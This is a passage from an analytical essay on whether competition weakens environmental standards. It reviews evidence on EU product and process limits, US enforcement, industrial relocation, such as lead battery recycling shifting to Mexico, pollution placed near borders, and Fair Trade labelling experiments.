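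Timing explains some of the difference. Most countries in the sample had limits on car exhausts by 1980, while many adopted limits for combustion plants only in the 1990s and so had fewer years to tighten them. Timing does not explain the difference for discharge limits, which more than half of the countries already had by 1990. Governments seem to have adopted discharge limits quite willingly but not often tightened them afterwards.

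### How strict the limits became

Counts also don't measure the size of each change, so a 1 percent cut in a limit has the same weight as a 90 percent cut. The 2012 article partly makes up for this by giving the average limit among the countries that had one.

| Average limit | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol (grams per litre) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Carbon monoxide from cars (grams per kilometre) | 29.72 | 5.69 | 2.68 | 2.50 |
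| Sulphur dioxide from combustion plants (milligrams per cubic metre) | 1,625 | 582 | 462 | 386 |
| Copper in discharges (milligrams per litre) | 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Zinc in discharges (milligrams per litre) | 2.21 | 2.39 | 3.44 | 3.39 |

Limits on cars and fuel fell by more than 90 percent in 25 years. Limits for combustion plants also fell substantially, but the average limits on copper, zinc and organic waste in discharges became laxer.

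The average limit can become laxer without any country relaxing its rule. Suppose one country limits copper to 0.5 milligrams per litre and two others have no limit. If those two adopt a limit of 2 milligrams, the average rises from 0.5 to 1.5, although the law is now stricter in two countries and unchanged in the third. The number of countries with a copper limit rose from 7 in 1980 to 17 in 2005, so this effect could explain much of the apparent loosening.

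The figures for discharges are also inconsistent between publications. *Is There Convergence of National Environmental Policies?* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2009), which used data from the same research projects, reported that the average copper limit fell from 5.92 in 1980 to 0.93 in 2000. In the 2012 article, it rose over the same period. The figures for cars differ slightly between the two publications but show the same trend. We can therefore be confident that product standards became much stricter, but not about whether the average discharge limit rose or fell.

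The working paper's data on bathing water are another example of how averages can mislead. The average limit on bacteria rose from 1,000 in 1970 to 7,556 in 2000, while the share of countries with a policy on bathing water grew from 21 to 92 percent. Holzinger and colleagues remark that the rising average looks like a race to the bottom, but new policies with lenient limits are a more likely explanation, because countries do not trade bathing water and a beach cannot move to a laxer country.

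### Having a rule and having a strict one

The working paper also covers 40 environmental policies, including many without a numerical limit. The average policy was in force in 11 percent of the 24 countries in 1970, 46 percent in 1990 and 78 percent in 2000. Among policies that affect trade, process policies spread at about the same pace as product policies. By 2000, all 24 countries regulated lead in petrol, and 23 had some policy on copper in factory discharges.

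Countries therefore adopt the same kinds of process rules but make less effort to tighten them. The claim that process standards stay local is wrong if it means that other countries do not regulate the same problem.

If a large, strict market pulls other countries towards its product standards, their limits should become more alike. Holzinger and colleagues tested this with the coefficient of variation, which divides the typical gap between countries' limits by the average limit. Between 1980 and 2000, the coefficient rose from 0.38 to 0.72 for product standards, so the limits became less alike, and fell from 1.00 to 0.79 for process standards.

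The coefficient can mislead when limits fall steeply, so this result is weaker evidence against Vogel than it appears. If two countries allow 30 and 40 grams of a pollutant and later allow 2 and 4, the gap between them shrinks from 10 grams to 2, but the coefficient rises because the gap has grown relative to the average. The coefficient can also change when new countries enter the comparison. Among countries that already had a limit in 1990, both kinds of standard became more alike across countries over the following decade, and the coefficient ended at 0.64 for each.

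Holzinger and colleagues also found that lax countries tightened most standards faster than strict countries did. Based on the more pessimistic version of the theory, they had expected strict countries to loosen their process standards toward those of lax countries, but they found no such pattern.

### What went with tightening

To explain the upward changes, Holzinger and Sommerer counted how many standards each country tightened each year. They then used regression, which estimates how closely the count is related to one factor while holding other measured factors constant.

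The three measures of exposure to competition were trade openness (exports plus imports as a share of the economy), the inflow of foreign investment, and an index of freedom to trade from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank. The index gives higher scores to countries with low tariffs and few controls on capital.

Trade openness and foreign investment had no significant relationship with tightening, for either kind of standard. The index had a significant relationship with the tightening of product standards, but not of process standards. Countries that scored one point higher on the index tightened product standards about 19 percent more often. With controls for other factors, such as EU membership and income, the estimate fell to about 14 percent and was significant only at the 10 percent level.

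This result fits Vogel's account, but it depends on how the data are analysed. In the 2012 article, Holzinger and Sommerer used a slightly different set of factors and analysed the years before and after 1990 separately. The relationship between the index and product standards was no longer significant in either period.

None of the three measures captures the California effect very well. Vogel's argument depends on whom a country trades with. If two countries export the same number of cars, one to Germany and the other to a country without exhaust limits, they would have the same trade openness, but only the first would face pressure to tighten its rules. The weak results for trade are therefore weaker evidence against his theory than they appear.

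Political institutions had a clearer relationship with tightening. With other factors held constant, EU members tightened the 17 standards about 39 percent more often than other countries, and product standards alone about 36 percent more often. The estimate for process standards was almost identical, but so imprecise that the true figure could be anything from a third fewer tightenings to nearly three times as many. This estimate therefore does not rule out an effect of membership on process standards.

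Holzinger and Sommerer counted 35 international environmental agreements and organisations. Joining them was significantly associated with the tightening of process standards but not of product standards. Holzinger and Sommerer think this is because the EU had already harmonised all six product standards but only three of the eight process standards, which left more room for other agreements to affect process standards.

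Public concern may also have mattered more for process standards. Countries with a national Greenpeace office tightened these standards about twice as often as countries without one, but there was no clear difference for product standards. The office is probably a sign of public concern rather than its cause, and in the 2012 article the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if market pressure helps to raise product standards while process standards depend on voters.

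The 2012 article also reports a possible sign of regulatory chill. After 1990, countries that depended more on trade tightened their standards less often. By its estimate, a country whose trade was as large as its economy made about a third fewer upward changes than one whose trade was half as large as its economy. The researchers are rightly cautious about this result, because the relationship is absent before 1990 and is not significant for product or process standards taken separately.

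### The race to Brussels

Holzinger and Sommerer conclude that European and international cooperation did most to raise standards. In what they call a "race to Brussels", governments and companies that fear being undercut ask the EU for a common rule that also binds their competitors, instead of waiting for competition to weaken their rules.

The researchers argue that a common standard works like a cartel for companies. A steelmaker minds an expensive rule less if every rival has to obey it. An ordinary cartel tends to break down because each member gains by cheating, but courts can enforce a European directive. Governments also have a political reason to favor a common standard, since they can blame the EU if voters find the rule too lax or industry finds it too strict. If the EU adopts a strict rule that a country already has, that country's officials and companies need not change anything.

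The timing offers some support. For six of the standards, the researchers looked at what countries were doing before the EU first acted. Nine of the 24 countries had their own limit on lead in petrol five years before the EU directive, and twelve did one year before it. For sulphur dioxide from combustion plants, the number rose from nine to fourteen. National rules were therefore already spreading and generally becoming stricter, and companies in the strict countries would have begun to worry about competitors elsewhere at that point.

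The dispute over catalytic converters is a more direct example. According to Holzinger's earlier research, a large German carmaker itself proposed to the environment minister that converters be made compulsory, provided the rule applied throughout the European Community. The company thought it was ahead in the technology and did not want to bear the cost alone.

Other motives could also explain the sequence. Sulphur dioxide drifts across borders, so governments needed a common rule to protect their own forests whether or not they feared competition. Car and fuel companies wanted to avoid making several versions of their products. Holzinger and Sommerer acknowledge that their data cannot separate these motives.

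Finding that EU members tightened standards is also somewhat circular when the EU required them to do so. The researchers partly answer this objection by pointing out that only five of the 24 countries belonged to the European Community in 1970, and that 42 percent of the upward changes took place outside the EU or concerned standards that the EU did not regulate. European law therefore cannot have directly required more than 58 percent of the changes.

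The idea of a race to Brussels fits less well with Scharpf's view that poor countries will block expensive common rules on production. The EU agreed on limits for combustion plants in 1988, but by 2005 it had not harmonised any of the five limits on factory discharges. Jonathan Golub found that the EU's common product standards were close to those of its strictest members, but that its process rules were considerably weaker. These findings suggest that governments overcome the deadlock Scharpf describes only in some cases.

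Cross-border harm may determine which process standards tighten. Smoke from a power station damages forests in other countries, which gives their governments a reason to demand limits and perhaps to offer something in return. Metals in a river mostly harm people nearby, although a river like the Rhine carries them into other countries. Limits on combustion plants and on discharges are both process standards. Neither changes the product, and inspectors have to visit the plant to check either one. Yet governments kept tightening the limits on combustion plants and often loosened those on discharges. This comparison supports the idea that process standards stall partly because the harm is local. It cannot separate the effect of local harm from the effect of EU law, because the EU regulated only one of the two groups.

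### Exporters, neighbours and California

Two studies of car standards measure trade in the way Vogel's argument requires. Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer found that developing countries that exported more cars and car parts to places with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards at home. Eri Saikawa, who studied how car emission standards spread around the world, also concluded that pressure from export markets helped raise them.

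These findings are better evidence for the California effect than anything in the European data, because most of the countries had no legal obligation to follow the strict market's rules. But a government that wants a modern car industry may adopt European limits and seek European customers as parts of one plan, in which case neither would cause the other. The effect of exports can also be slow, since Canada took a long time to match American limits.

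Fredriksson and Millimet found that California had little influence on what other states spent on pollution control. They based their test on yardstick competition, the idea that voters judge their own government by comparing it with others. Even neighbouring states, whose residents could most easily make the comparison, did not seem to follow California.

Most of that spending takes place in factories and power stations, so the result is more relevant to process standards than to cars. But costs also depend on a state's industries and the age of its plants, and a state could copy a Californian rule without its costs rising and falling with California's.

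Neumayer expected regulatory chill to be worst in climate policy, but Linsenmeier and colleagues reported in 2023 that when one country introduces a carbon price, its neighbours become more likely to do so as well. This does not prove that neighbours influence each other, since they often have similar economies and voters. The finding still makes it harder to argue that governments respond to a costly rule next door only by undercutting it.

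### Laxity in enforcement

All the counts so far concern written law. Holzinger and Sommerer defend this choice by arguing that the theory is about what governments decide, whereas actual pollution depends on many other things, including how well officials apply the law. But governments also decide how many inspectors to hire and how often to impose fines. A government that wants to please a factory's owners may prefer to send fewer inspectors, because changing the law would attract more attention. If so, competition could weaken process standards without appearing in the 918 changes. The eastern European discharge limits, which were strict on paper but not applied, show how far law and practice can differ.

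The United States is a good place to look for this kind of laxity because federal law sets many environmental standards, but most states issue the permits and inspect the sites themselves. Differences between states therefore appear mainly in how they apply the same law. In 1996 Congress's audit office found that the water pollution permits allowed at facilities of similar size varied more than tenfold between states. When a state fails to penalise polluters, the federal government rarely does so itself.

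To test for a race to the bottom, researchers look for an asymmetric response, because states can differ, or even influence one another, without such a race. Suppose a state inspects its mines ten times a year. If states that compete with it for the same business inspect theirs six times, the theory predicts that it will cut its inspections. If they inspect fourteen times, it has no reason to do more, since it already has the advantage. A state that moves towards its competitors in both cases is probably imitating or learning from them.

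Early results conflicted. Neal Woods found the asymmetric pattern in a 2006 study of how states enforced surface mining law. States that were stricter than their competitors tended to relax enforcement, and laxer states did not respond in the same way. In 2007 David Konisky examined the enforcement of federal pollution laws and found that states responded to their competitors in both directions, which does not show a race to the bottom.

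Konisky and Woods have since worked together on a longer record, covering 35 years of state enforcement of both surface mining and air pollution law, and found robust evidence of the asymmetric pattern. For mining, the effect was stronger under Republican presidents. They think competition may hold enforcement down, but they do not conclude that enforcement collapsed.

This is the best statistical evidence that competition weakens process standards, and it concerns enforcement, which studies of written law do not measure. It also gives some support to Gareth Porter's suspicion that governments hold back on enforcement because they fear competition from their neighbours, although the evidence comes from American states, which are far richer than the countries he had in mind.

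A plausible explanation for the stronger effect under Republican presidents is that those administrations supervise the states less closely, which gives states that want to relax enforcement more freedom to do so. If so, federal supervision works like a common minimum for enforcement as long as the federal government applies it.

Some doubts remain about whether competition for business is the cause. If it is, the states most exposed to competition should respond most strongly, but attempts to confirm this have had little success. Of several measures of exposure, only the size of a state's economy seems to matter, and the evidence for that is modest. In some cases, only the states expected to be least exposed responded. Enforcement is also hard to measure, because fewer fines may mean that officials have become lenient or that companies have started to obey the law.

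Mining may also be a special case. A coal company cannot move a deposit to another state, but it can produce more from its mines in one state and less in another, and buyers care mainly about the price. A small difference in compliance costs could therefore shift output quickly without any mine closing. A carmaker deciding where to build a factory has many things to consider besides these costs.

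### What officials say

Statistics show how states behave but not why. In the 1990s the lawyer Kirsten Engel surveyed state officials about their decisions. A substantial minority reported that their state had relaxed environmental standards to attract industry or keep it from leaving.

Officials had little reason to invent this, since it does not reflect well on them. Their answers support the view that competition for firms is a real motive and not just something economists assume. We cannot tell from these answers how much standards fell as a result. We also cannot tell whether the companies would really have left, because officials would report the same motive even if the threat was empty.

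The survey can be reconciled with the counts of written law. A government can tighten its limits several times over 30 years and still give way to particular companies, for example by granting a generous permit or overlooking a violation. Regulatory chill could also have kept it from tightening them further.

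## Natural experiments: whether factories and pollution move

Officials who relax a standard to keep a factory assume that it would otherwise leave. This assumption is hard to test because places with strict rules differ from places with lax ones in other ways. For example, good roads and skilled workers may attract a lot of industry to a county, and the resulting pollution may lead to strict rules. If those advantages also help the county's factories grow quickly, the strict rules will look harmless or even helpful.

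Researchers cannot assign rules to factories at random, so they look for natural experiments, in which the law tightens in some places but not in comparable ones. Suppose foundry jobs fall by 4 percent in counties where a rule tightens and rise by 1 percent in similar counties where it does not. If jobs would otherwise have changed at the same rate in both groups, the rule reduced foundry jobs in the stricter counties by about 5 percent relative to the others. Researchers can partly check that assumption by looking at whether foundry jobs followed similar trends in both groups before the rule changed.

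### American counties that failed air standards

The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to national limits on carbon monoxide, ozone, sulphur dioxide and particulates (soot and dust) in the air. Where the air exceeds a limit, plants that emit the pollutant face much stricter rules. A company that invests heavily there has to install state-of-the-art controls, and since amendments in 1977, it has also had to offset the new emissions with larger cuts elsewhere in the county. Where the air meets the limit, new plants can use cheaper equipment, and the rules hardly affect existing ones.

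In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, Greenstone (2002) combined data on which counties failed each limit with 1.75 million census records of manufacturing plants from 1967 to 1987. He compared polluting plants in failing counties with similar plants elsewhere, with cleaner plants in the same county, and with themselves in periods when their county passed. The comparison with cleaner plants helps separate the effects of the rules from those of local slumps. For example, Pittsburgh's county failed all four limits during the recession of the early 1980s, which hurt both clean and dirty factories.

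His estimates for ozone show how much the comparison matters.

| What the estimate compares | Change in jobs at ozone-emitting plants over five years |
|---|---|
| Ozone-emitting plants in failing and passing counties | +6.8% |
| The same, allowing for how other plants in the county fared | +2.5% |
| The same, also allowing for local shocks, each plant's usual growth and the other three limits | −4.9% |

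With the fullest set of controls, a county's failure to meet the carbon monoxide limit reduced jobs at the plants concerned by 16.3 percent over five years. The estimates for sulphur dioxide and particulates were small and could easily be due to chance. Across all four limits, Greenstone estimated that failing counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to passing ones between 1972 and 1987, or 3.4 percent of American manufacturing employment, with a margin of error from about 118,000 to 1,065,000. He also estimated losses of $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output, but both margins of error include zero.

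We cannot tell from these figures how many jobs left the country. If 40 jobs move from a failing county to a passing one, the first county loses 40 and the second gains 40, so the method counts a loss of 80 although the country has lost none. Greenstone doubted that all the missing jobs had moved within the United States. Steelworks and paper mills are expensive to move, and a county that passes now may fail later. Of the 945 counties that failed at least one limit, only 21 had unchanged results for all four limits throughout.

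In *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that Greenstone inferred each county's status from its own monitors, whereas before 1978 the EPA judged whole regions, each a group of counties that share the same air. Using the official regions for 1972, they found no convincing overall effect on jobs in polluting industries, perhaps because regulators concentrated on the dirtiest counties in each region and left the rest alone.

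An analysis using the EPA's list of failing counties for 1978 found that the 433 counties that failed the particulate limit together had about 525,000 fewer jobs in polluting industries, on average over the following decade, than they would otherwise have had. That total is close to Greenstone's, but it comes mainly from particulates, for which he found little effect. We can be fairly confident that the strict air rules held back polluting industry where they applied, but less confident about which limits did so.

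### Multinationals' production abroad

Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, used the same county designations to test whether American multinationals moved production abroad. (FDI is foreign direct investment, such as buying or expanding a factory in another country.) She followed 2,235 firms from 1966 to 1999 and calculated the share of each firm's American plants in each industry that came under the stricter rules. This let her compare firms in the same industry whose plants happened to be in different counties, and compare a firm's polluting businesses with its clean ones.

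The average level of regulation, which affected about 6 percent of a firm's plants in an industry, raised the firm's foreign assets in that industry by 5.3 percent and its foreign output by 9 percent. The total increase in foreign assets equaled only about 0.6 percent of the multinationals' American assets in polluting industries. A rule that applied equally in every county might have had a larger effect, because firms could not have avoided it by moving within the United States. But the sample leaves out companies that never produced abroad, which would probably respond less.

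Hanna found no sign that the regulated firms favoured developing countries. About four-fifths of the firms' foreign assets were in rich countries, and stricter rules at home did not change that share. Large firms accounted for most of the increase. They seem to have produced more at plants they already owned abroad, since regulation did not make firms more likely to start a new foreign investment or enter more countries. Hanna found only weak evidence that they then shipped more goods back to the United States.

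These results support the claim that strict process standards push some production abroad. They give little support to the idea of pollution havens, because most of that production went to countries that probably had fairly strict rules too.

### Used batteries and Mexican newborns

Hanna's figures are averages across many industries, and an average can hide a large shift in one of them. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, studied one industry, the recycling of lead from used car batteries, which can release lead into the air. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in air from 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.15, while Mexico's stayed at 1.5. American companies had few places besides Mexico to send used batteries, because the United States has not ratified the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous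 waste, and had separate export agreements for such waste only with Canada and Mexico.

Lead in the air near the American plants that had exceeded the new limit fell by about 44 percent relative to places already below it. Five of the 15 battery recyclers operating in 2007 had closed by the end of 2014. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. Mexico's recyclers grew much faster than similar industries there.

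| Growth in value added in Mexico | 2003–2008 | 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Battery recycling | 62.2% | 243.2% |
| Other primary metal industries (average) | 77.5% | −2.2% |

Mexico did not regularly measure lead in the air outside its capital, so Tanaka and colleagues looked at birthweights. They compared mothers who lived within two miles of a recycling plant with mothers who lived two to four miles away and gave birth in the same hospital in the same year. After the American rule changed, the share of babies near the plants weighing less than 2.5 kilograms, which had been 9.5 percent, rose by 2 percentage points relative to the areas slightly farther away. In hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mainly serve poorer families, the increase was 4.8 points from a starting level of 12.8 percent. There was no clear effect in private or other public hospitals.

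The evidence on output is thin because it comes from three censuses that covered between 8 and 15 recycling plants. The evidence on births is stronger because low birthweight became more common near the plants in 2009, after showing no upward trend there. The effect on poorer families is larger than most studies of pollution and birthweight have found. Tanaka and colleagues think an effect this large is plausible because lead is very toxic, recycling plants emit a lot of it, and these mothers had limited access to good health care.

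### Carbon emissions

A limit on carbon dioxide emissions fails if the emissions simply move abroad. In *Exporting Pollution*, Ben-David, Jang and colleagues (2021) used data on multinationals' carbon dioxide emissions in each country. They found that firms with headquarters in strict countries carried out polluting activities in countries with weaker policies. Like the firms Hanna studied, many already had plants abroad, which the researchers note makes shifting production cheap. Even so, firms from strict countries emitted less worldwide, so the shift did not cancel out the cuts at home. Governments can try to limit such shifts by charging importers for the carbon emitted in production.

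Stricter rules at home explained most of this pattern, and lax rules abroad did much less to attract the emissions. A government has little reason to join a race to the bottom if loosening its rules attracts few firms. The study is weaker evidence of cause than the work on American counties because it compares many countries' policies instead of following one sudden change, and those countries differ in other ways that affect where firms produce.

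### Why many studies find little relocation

In its *World Development Report* for 2020, the World Bank stated that strict environmental rules had not led to large relocations to countries with laxer ones. Most earlier research also suggested this. Tanaka and colleagues summarise seven reviews of this research, published between 2004 and 2021. The reviews found some evidence that strict rules reduce exports of polluting goods, increase imports of them, and encourage companies to invest abroad, but little direct evidence that polluting production has moved from rich countries to poor ones.

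Hanna cites a 1997 study in which Gunnar Eskeland and Ann Harrison found little sign that foreign investors in Mexico, Venezuela, Morocco and Côte d'Ivoire concentrated in polluting industries. Foreign-owned plants there used energy more efficiently than local ones. Hanna also cites two studies in which foreign investors tended to choose places with stricter rules.

Some of the conflict comes from method. Many studies that found little relocation compared countries or states by broad measures of strictness, and stricter places tend to have other things investors want. Greenstone's ozone estimates show that such comparisons can hide job losses or even make them look like gains. Poor comparisons can also exaggerate relocation. When Hanna did not control for lasting differences between firms, her estimate of the effect on foreign assets more than doubled, perhaps because large companies are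 more likely both to own a regulated plant and to invest abroad.

The rest of the conflict probably comes from differences between industries, since few face rules costly enough to justify a move. Greenstone reports that even the heaviest polluters spent only 4 to 10 percent of their investment on pollution control equipment in 1986. Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier, whom Tanaka and colleagues cite, argue that the industries with the highest control costs tend to be the hardest to move. An average across all manufacturing therefore mixes many firms that have little reason to leave with a few that have reason to leave but cannot easily move.

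Tanaka and colleagues suggest that battery recycling is unusual because controlling its pollution is expensive and both used batteries and recycled lead are easy to ship. The cost may have mattered less than they imply. They cite an estimate that meeting the new limit would cost 14 American plants a total of $9.6 million a year. American recyclers produced about a million tonnes of lead a year, so that is only about $10 a tonne.

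One possible explanation is that a few old plants bore most of the cost. Another, which could also be true, is that a small difference in cost is enough to redirect easily shipped goods to existing plants. Johnson Controls, a large maker of car parts, had built a recycling plant in Mexico several years earlier. In June 2009, months after the American limit tightened, it announced a recycling plant in South Carolina, the first new one in the United States in 20 years. The stricter limit evidently did not make a modern American recycling plant unprofitable.

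The economic pressure that Scharpf expected on process standards is therefore real, but it seems to be strong only in a minority of industries.

### Pollution near borders

If governments mainly protect their own residents, they should be less careful about pollution that wind or water carries to people across a border. Places upstream or upwind of a border should then have more pollution. This prediction is a useful test of whether local harm affects how strictly governments regulate production.

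Hilary Sigman tested the idea in *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001), using data from a United Nations network of monitoring stations. Her results suggest that pollution may be substantially higher in rivers that cross national borders than in those within one country. But the estimates change when she allows for lasting differences between countries. A country with many shared rivers may have dirty water for other reasons, such as weak regulation nationwide, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

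The same reasoning applies to dams, which can leave people downstream with less water. *Damming the Commons* (Olmstead and Sigman, 2015) found that major dams are more common in areas some distance upstream of a foreign country. It also found some evidence that water treaties and international financing reduce this tendency, presumably because both give the people downstream some say in what happens upstream.

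In China, local officials had little reason to clean up rivers that flow into the next province. In *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders*, Matthew Kahn and his co-authors studied what happened when the central government began to consider water quality at provincial borders when promoting officials. The types of pollution covered by the new criteria fell at the borders, but heavy metals, which the criteria did not cover, did not. Officials apparently could have reduced the pollution earlier, but needed an incentive to protect people downstream.

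Wind can carry pollution across a border too. In *Gone with the Wind*, Monogan, Konisky and Woods (2017) mapped tens of thousands of American industrial sites and found that major air polluters were more likely to be near their state's downwind border than facilities that produce solid waste, which wind does not carry into the next state. If cheap land or good transport drew companies to border areas, both kinds of facility should have clustered there.

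Monogan and colleagues report that the pattern was stronger for plants with highly toxic emissions. It was also stronger in states that offered companies more incentives to locate there, and weaker in states with strong environmental programmes. This suggests state policy plays some part, though the evidence on motives is indirect. In *Why Some of the Worst Polluters in America Sit on State Borders*, Monogan told Vice that the researchers had never found anyone who admitted choosing a site so that pollution would blow into the next state. Konisky told the magazine that firms look for places where they will meet less political opposition. Companies could therefore produce the pattern even if state officials did nothing to encourage it.

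Power stations show a similar pattern. *Downwind and Out* (Morehouse and Rubin, 2026) found that companies and officials disproportionately placed coal plants where less of the pollution would reach people in the same county or state. They did not do this with gas plants, which pollute less and so gave them less reason to send the pollution elsewhere. According to a summary of the paper, 50 to 75 percent of coal plants' emissions leave the state within 12 hours.

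Other places then have to deal with the pollution. Greenstone noted that almost all of the American Northeast failed the ozone limit at some point, partly because of emissions from the Ohio Valley. So factories in the Northeast faced stricter rules partly because of pollution from other states.

The American evidence also suggests that local harm matters even where verification is fairly easy. Federal law lets the EPA enforce air rules in every state, so state borders do not keep regulators out of polluting plants as national borders do. Polluters still cluster where their smoke leaves the state.

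### Whether governments loosened their rules

None of these studies shows that a government loosened a rule because factories had left or might leave. The American air limits were federal, so a state that lost factories could not loosen them to win the factories back, although it could enforce them less strictly. Hanna reports that in 1997 companies lobbied the federal government, without success, against a change in the ozone standard that would have roughly doubled the number of counties failing it.

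Mexico did not loosen its limit for lead in air to attract battery recyclers, and it later tightened other rules on them. Reports and press coverage drew attention to the danger of lead from the recycling plants, and in April 2014 the government proposed a new standard for their emissions, which took effect in January 2015. This is consistent with governments responding to local harm, since the people at risk now lived in Mexico. But the new standard came six years after the trade in used batteries began to grow.

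The EPA's switch from regions to counties in 1978 is a more ambiguous case. Under the regional system, 2,069 counties, about two-thirds of the total, counted as failing the particulate limit. The switch reduced that number to 433 just as Congress made the rules for new plants in failing areas much more expensive. Cropper and colleagues think the EPA switched partly because applying those rules to most of the country would have held back economic growth. If they are right, the EPA narrowed the area where the strict rules applied partly out of concern for industry, without changing the limits themselves. However, they infer this motive from the effects of the switch and cite no agency statement of it.

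## Field experiments: what buyers reward and what inspectors can verify

If shoppers would pay more for goods from clean or humane workplaces, strict process standards could spread without help from trade law. Researchers can test this by labeling a product in some shops but not others and comparing sales. But a label is useful only if someone can verify how the producer operates, and experiments with auditors and pollution monitors show how difficult that is.

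### Fair Trade coffee in 26 shops

The Fair Trade label certifies, among other things, that coffee farmers received a guaranteed minimum price and that nobody used forced or child labour on the farm. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, tested the label in 26 shops of an American grocery chain, using the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, which customers scooped from bins. Each shop displayed the Fair Trade label on these bins for four weeks and a similar label with only the brand name for another four, in random order. The brand label controlled for any attention a new label might attract.

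Sales of the two coffees were about 10 percent higher with the Fair Trade label, at the same price. In a second experiment, the researchers kept Fair Trade labels on the bins throughout and raised the price by a dollar a pound for four weeks, when the label linked the higher price to Fair Trade.

| Coffee | Usual price per pound | Test price | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Roast | $11.99 | $12.99 | Up 2%, which could be chance |
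| Coffee blend | $10.99 | $11.99 | Down more than 30% |

People who bought the cheaper coffee reacted much as they would to any price rise. Some of them probably switched to the only other coffee at $10.99, although the estimated increase in that coffee's sales is imprecise.

French Roast customers behaved differently. In the chain's past promotions, sales of each coffee had changed by about 4 percent for every 1 percent change in price, so an extra dollar would normally have cut French Roast sales by about a third. The estimate is consistent with a fall of up to about 13 percent, which would still be much smaller than usual.

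French Roast sold about 17 pounds a week in each shop and the blend about 9, so roughly two-thirds of the labelled coffee went to a group of customers who accepted a premium of 8 percent. The chain did not record who bought what, so this figure does not measure the share of individual shoppers who would pay more.

It is probably also higher than the share elsewhere, because the chain was relatively expensive and had a reputation for supporting environmental and social causes. When Hainmueller and colleagues surveyed about 450 of its shoppers, 90 percent knew what the Fair Trade label meant. National surveys a few years earlier had found that only 23 to 39 percent of Americans recognised it.

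### Labels on clothes, towels and meals

Experiments with clothing found a similar split between expensive and cheap goods. *The Socially Conscious Consumer* (Hainmueller and Hiscox, 2015) reports tests run with Gap in 111 Banana Republic factory stores. Labels about fair labour standards raised sales of a more expensive women's item by 14 percent, but had no discernible effect on sales of cheaper items.

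In an earlier test, Hiscox and his student Nicholas Smyth labelled towels and candles as made in a safe and healthy workplace without discrimination. They ran the test in ABC Carpet and Home, a Manhattan housewares store that The Harvard Crimson described as upscale. Sales of the labelled brands rose by about 10 percent, and by 16 to 33 percent when the store also raised their prices by 10 to 20 percent.

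Shoppers may have taken the higher price as a sign of better quality, so the result is weak evidence that people want ethical towels more when they cost more. The test also compared different brands in a single store, so something else about those brands, or about the weeks when they carried the label, could have raised their sales. Hainmueller and Hiscox designed the later experiments partly to avoid these problems.

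In a much larger experiment, described in *Got Beef with Beef*, Ho and Page (2025) tested carbon labels on more than 200,000 customers of an American food-services company. The labels reduced customers' carbon footprints by only 0.6 percent. They also raised the company's profits by 0.9 percent, as more customers stayed with it.

This is a harder test of buyers' concern than the coffee experiment, because a diner who wants a smaller footprint usually has to choose a different dish, while a coffee drinker can buy the same coffee as before. Still, the result suggests that a company can profit from a label that does little to reduce the harm it describes.

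### What people say and what they buy

Far more people say they care when surveyed. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which more than three-quarters of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said at least a dollar more. In another, from 1999, 76 percent of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if someone certified that it did not come from a sweatshop.

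Fair Trade coffee nevertheless had only a little over 3 percent of the American retail coffee market around the time of the experiment. Many shops did not stock certified coffee and many shoppers did not know the label, so the gap between 76 and 3 percent overstates people's insincerity. But people also like to give answers that make them look good, and they can do that in a survey without spending any money.

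Surveys can still be useful if researchers design them to imitate real choices. *Fast Fashion or Clean Clothes*, a survey of demand for ethically made clothing, varied price, cost and competition in its simulations. Many of its results matched those of earlier field experiments.

Buyers care somewhat about how producers make things. When prices are equal, a credible label attracts some buyers, and some customers will pay about 8 percent more for labeled goods. But when buying cheaper goods, people mostly act as if they were indifferent, and even sympathetic shoppers often choose the lowest price.

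A modest sales gain can pay only for an inexpensive process standard. Suppose a company sells 1,000 bags of coffee a month and earns $2 on each, or $2,000. A label then raises sales by 10 percent, to 1,100 bags, with no change in price. If the standard behind the label costs 10 cents a bag, the company's earnings rise to $2,090, but at 30 cents a bag they fall to $1,870. The company breaks even at about 18 cents a bag.

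Competition could then spread the inexpensive standard further. In the coffee experiment, the Fair Trade label on French Roast reduced sales of the unlabelled Extra Dark version by about 9 percent. If a rival company made the Extra Dark, it would have some reason to seek certification too. This resembles the California effect, except that the pressure comes from customers rather than the law.

These experiments also concern goods that people choose from a shelf. They provide little evidence about steel or industrial solvents, which companies buy in bulk and use to make other products. The final customer may never learn which furnace the steel in a washing machine came from, so a label on the steel would have to influence a purchasing manager instead.

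### Why a process is harder to check than a product

Economists sort product qualities into three groups: those buyers can see before paying, such as colour; those they discover by using the product, such as taste; and those they never observe. Most facts about production belong to the last group. A coffee drinker can stop buying coffee that tastes bad, but cannot tell from the taste whether the farmer received a fair price. For such facts, buyers therefore have to rely entirely on certification, which Scharpf saw as a way to help buyers who cannot judge quality.

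Governments have a similar problem. If a customs officer suspects that a cable contains too much cadmium, a laboratory can test it. The cadmium content doesn't change after the cable leaves the factory, and the manufacturer doesn't have to cooperate. If the manufacturer disputes the result, another laboratory can test another cable from the same shipment.

Factory emissions usually leave no trace in the finished product, so someone has to measure them as they happen. They also change from day to day as the factory changes its fuel or output or switches its filters on and off, so one measurement is weak evidence of emissions during the rest of the year.

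Surprise matters much more for the same reason. Suppose a factory saves electricity by leaving its filters off one day in five. If inspectors come unannounced on three random days a year, the chance that they find the filters off at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If the factory knows the dates, the chance is close to zero. Continuous monitoring would solve this, but it costs more, and somebody has to make sure nobody tampers with the instruments.

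A foreign government cannot enter production sites at will, so it usually has to rely on local officials or private auditors, both of whom may have reasons to be lenient.

### Who pays the auditor

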